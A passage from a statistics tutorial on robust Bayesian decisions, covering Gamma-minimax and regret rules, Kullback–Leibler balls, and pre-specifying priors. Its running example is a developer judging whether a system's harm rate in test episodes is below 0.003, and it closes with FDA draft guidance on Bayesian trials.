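If a decision is due while the range still includes the threshold, one option is the Gamma-minimax rule, which chooses the action that minimizes the largest expected loss over a class of priors, Γ (Gamma). *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces the rule to Robbins in 1951. It is the ordinary Bayesian rule if Γ contains one prior, and the minimax rule, which guards against the worst value of θ however implausible, if Γ contains every prior. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) defines Γ by a finite list of bounds on prior averages or probabilities, much like the statements an assessor makes in conservative Bayesian inference.

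Suppose that holding the system back incurs a loss of 1, and that deploying it incurs a loss of 20 if the harm rate exceeds 0.003 and no loss otherwise. The expected loss from deploying is 20 × P(θ > 0.003), so deploying is the better choice when that probability is below 0.05. Under the uniform prior, the expected loss from deploying is 0.99, so the developer deploys. Over the density-ratio class, that expected loss can reach 1.88, so a developer who minimizes the worst-case expected loss holds the system back.

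A variant minimises the largest expected regret instead of the largest expected loss. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best action for the true harm rate. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that the two rules agree under a single prior but can differ over a class of priors. For example, suppose P(θ > 0.003) ranges from 0.004 to 0.052 across the class. The largest expected loss is 1.04 for deploying and 1 for holding back, so the loss rule favours holding back. The largest expected regret is 0.988 for deploying and 0.996 for holding back, so the regret rule favours deploying.

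The result can also depend on when the analyst applies the rule. They can choose a complete plan before seeing the data, or wait and choose an action by its worst expected loss over the updated priors. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the two approaches do not generally lead to the same action.

The two coins used earlier to explain dilation give an example. A bet pays 1.10 if the fair coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. Before anyone learns whether the coins match, a plan to accept the bet in either case has an expected gain of 0.05 under every prior. Once they learn this, the lowest probability of heads across the class of priors is zero, so an analyst using the worst-case rule would refuse the bet whether or not the coins match. An analyst who intends to use a worst-case rule should therefore state in advance which version they will use.

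### A ball around the posterior

Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, apply the worst-case rule to the posterior instead of the prior. They consider every distribution within a relative entropy C of the posterior, which they call a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius C. This covers errors in the prior and the likelihood together, and only for the quantities that affect the loss. For an action a with loss Lₐ(θ), the least favourable distribution in the ball is

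posterior(θ) × exp{λ Lₐ(θ)} ÷ (a constant)

where λ grows with C. As in Ho's method, an analyst can approximate it by reweighting existing draws.

In the running example, the loss from deploying depends only on which side of 0.003 the harm rate lies. The least favourable distribution therefore multiplies the posterior density by one number above the limit and another below it. Raising P(θ > 0.003) from 0.049 to 0.10 takes factors of 2.02 and 0.95, and the radius is

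0.1 × ln(0.1/0.0494) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9506) = 0.021 nats

A nat is the unit of relative entropy when the logarithms are natural. The table gives the radius needed for other values.

| Highest P(θ > 0.003) in the ball | Radius in nats | Assumption that gives the same probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.0000036 | Beta(1.006, 1) prior |
| 0.094 | 0.017 | Worst prior in the density-ratio class, factor 2 |
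| 0.10 | 0.021 | |
| 0.198 | 0.14 | Beta(2, 1) prior |
| 0.367 | 0.48 | Worst 1% contamination |
| 0.74 | 1.66 | Ten near-copies of each of 100 situations |

Watson and Holmes also try a less pessimistic method, which reweights the posterior draws at random many times and records how often each action is best. They compare the methods on a fictitious choice between a publicly funded vaccine and the status quo. The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss, but its loss varies more. The worst-case rule switches to the vaccine at a very small radius, but under random reweighting the vaccine is never more likely than the status quo to be the best choice.

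Their second example shows that a decision's sensitivity may not matter much. They compared schedules for breast cancer screening, and the best one under their model started at age 59, with a screen every 15 months. Small changes to the model made another schedule the best, but the expected losses of similar schedules hardly differed. Here the analyst can report that the best schedule is uncertain and use any of the good ones.

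The developer's decision is different, because 1% contamination can raise the expected loss of deploying from 0.99 to 7.3. If the developer has to decide now, it is sensible to use the worst case, because the possible loss from deploying is so much larger than the loss from waiting. If someone else will decide, the developer can report that the question is open and explain which beliefs support the claim and which do not.

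### Too cautious, or not cautious enough?

Watson and Holmes themselves reject the full minimax rule as extremely pessimistic, because it ignores the evidence about which values of θ are plausible. Restricting the rule to a ball of distributions limits that pessimism, but Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, object that each action gets its own least favourable distribution. In the vaccine example, the analyst judges each option, vaccination or the status quo, as if that option will go badly.

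Watson and Holmes's paper contains a partial answer to this objection. The analyst can find the worst distribution for the difference in loss between two actions, which compares both actions under the same distribution. The objection does not affect the developer's choice, since holding back has a loss of 1 under every distribution.

The radius is harder to defend. Robert and Rousseau consider these balls too abstract to choose a radius by intuition, and Watson and Holmes agree that calibration is an open problem. Watson and Holmes mention McCulloch's proposal to translate the radius into a comparison of two coins. The difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.021 nats, but it is unclear what this implies about harm rates. They also suggest stopping before 1% of the draws carry 99% of the weight. That sets no limit here, because even a distribution entirely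 above 0.003 would spread its weight evenly over about 5% of the draws.

Robert and Rousseau suggest setting limits on a quantity of interest instead. For example, a developer could decide that 0.10 is the highest plausible value of P(θ > 0.003) and read the corresponding radius off the table. But the ball then adds nothing to what they already assumed about that probability, and it helps only if they apply the same radius to another decision.

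A fixed radius can also make a conclusion look too secure. Robert and Rousseau show that when a large data set makes the posterior very narrow, a ball of fixed radius contains only distributions that lead to nearly the same decision, even if the model is badly wrong. After 3,000 harmless episodes, for example, a ball of radius 0.021 nats raises P(θ > 0.003) from 0.00012 to only 0.007. If the episodes were ten near-copies of each of 300 situations, the probability would be 0.40, and the ball would need a radius of 3.0 nats to reach that value. The developer should therefore examine known weaknesses of the likelihood separately.

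### Why not adjust the prior until the warnings stop?

Kallioinen and colleagues warn against "repeated tuning of priors until diagnostic warnings no longer appear". They say any response to a warning should draw on knowledge of the subject.

In the running example, replacing Beta(0.5, 0.5) with the uniform prior would remove the power-scaling warning, but it would also raise P(θ > 0.003) from 0.014 to 0.049 and make the claim fragile.

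Changing the prior to make a claim pass is worse. Suppose one of the 1,000 episodes ends in harm, so that P(θ > 0.003) is 0.198 under the uniform prior. The developer then switches to Beta(1, 600), which has a mean harm rate of about one in 600. The probability falls to 0.048 and the claim passes. Beta(1, 600) might have been a reasonable choice before the test, but switching to it afterwards amounts to adding 599 imagined harmless episodes because the real ones didn't support the claim.

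Fixing the class of priors and the decision threshold before the test prevents this. If the developer had specified every Beta(1, b) prior with b from 1 to 600, the range after the harmful episode would be 0.048 to 0.198, and they would have to report that the claim fails for some priors. A class fixed in advance can still be too narrow, but reviewers can object before anyone knows which choice would help the claim. If the developer later finds a mistake in a prior, they can correct it and report both the original and corrected results.

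### What studies report and what regulators ask for

Few published studies include such an analysis. A 2017 review by van de Schoot and colleagues found one in only 16.2% of applied Bayesian studies in psychology. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest that analysts lack methods that fit easily into their existing work. Another reason, according to Watson and Holmes, is that interest in robustness declined after the mid-1990s, when MCMC made much more flexible models practical. In 2026, Oganisian still described the uptake of Bayesian sensitivity analysis in causal inference as low.

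The US drug regulator, the FDA, asks for more in its nonbinding draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026). The draft recommends fixing the criterion for success in advance, usually as a minimum posterior probability that the treatment effect exceeds some threshold. The developer's claim that the harm rate is below 0.003 with at least 95% probability has the same form. The draft also asks sponsors to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol, and to simulate trials in which the prior conflicts with the data, including some where the drug has no effect.

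*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) interprets the draft as also requiring computation that reviewers can reproduce. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) lists among the draft's requirements sensitivity analyses and a measure of the prior's influence, such as its effective sample size. Effective sample size would be misleading in the running example. If a + b is the number of imagined episodes, the uniform prior is worth two and Beta(2, 1) three. Both look negligible beside 1,000 real episodes, but switching between them quadruples the target quantity.

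The FDA draft also allows some trials to use a criterion based on error rates, typically one that limits an ineffective drug's chance of success to 2.5%. If the developer's episodes are independent, a system with a harm rate above 0.003 has less than a 5% chance of completing 1,000 of them without harm, whatever the prior. Reducing that chance to 2.5% would take 1,228 episodes.

This guarantee needs no prior, but it does not give the probability that a system that passes is safe. If nine in ten tested systems have harm rates just above the limit and the rest never cause harm, 31% of the systems that pass are over the limit.

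The *bayprior* package can generate a report with a checklist based on the FDA draft, but reviewers still need to examine the alternatives it includes. According to the package's documentation, a sceptical prior should be centred on the null value, the result expected if the treatment offers no benefit. The null response rate in the documentation's worked example is 30%, but the code sets the sceptical prior's null value to 20%.

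A report on a safety claim should state six things. For the developer's 1,000 harmless episodes, they could be:

- Target quantity: the posterior probability that the harm rate exceeds 0.003.
- Threshold: 0.05, fixed before the test.
- Class of changes: priors in the density-ratio class with factor 2 around the uniform prior, and likelihood powers from 0.5 to 1.
- Method: exact bounds over both sets of changes.
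- Range: 0.025 to 0.094 if only the prior changes, 0.049 to 0.222 if only the likelihood changes, and 0.025 to 0.36 if both change.
- Smallest change that reverses the claim: a density-ratio factor of about 1.012, or a likelihood power just below 0.996.
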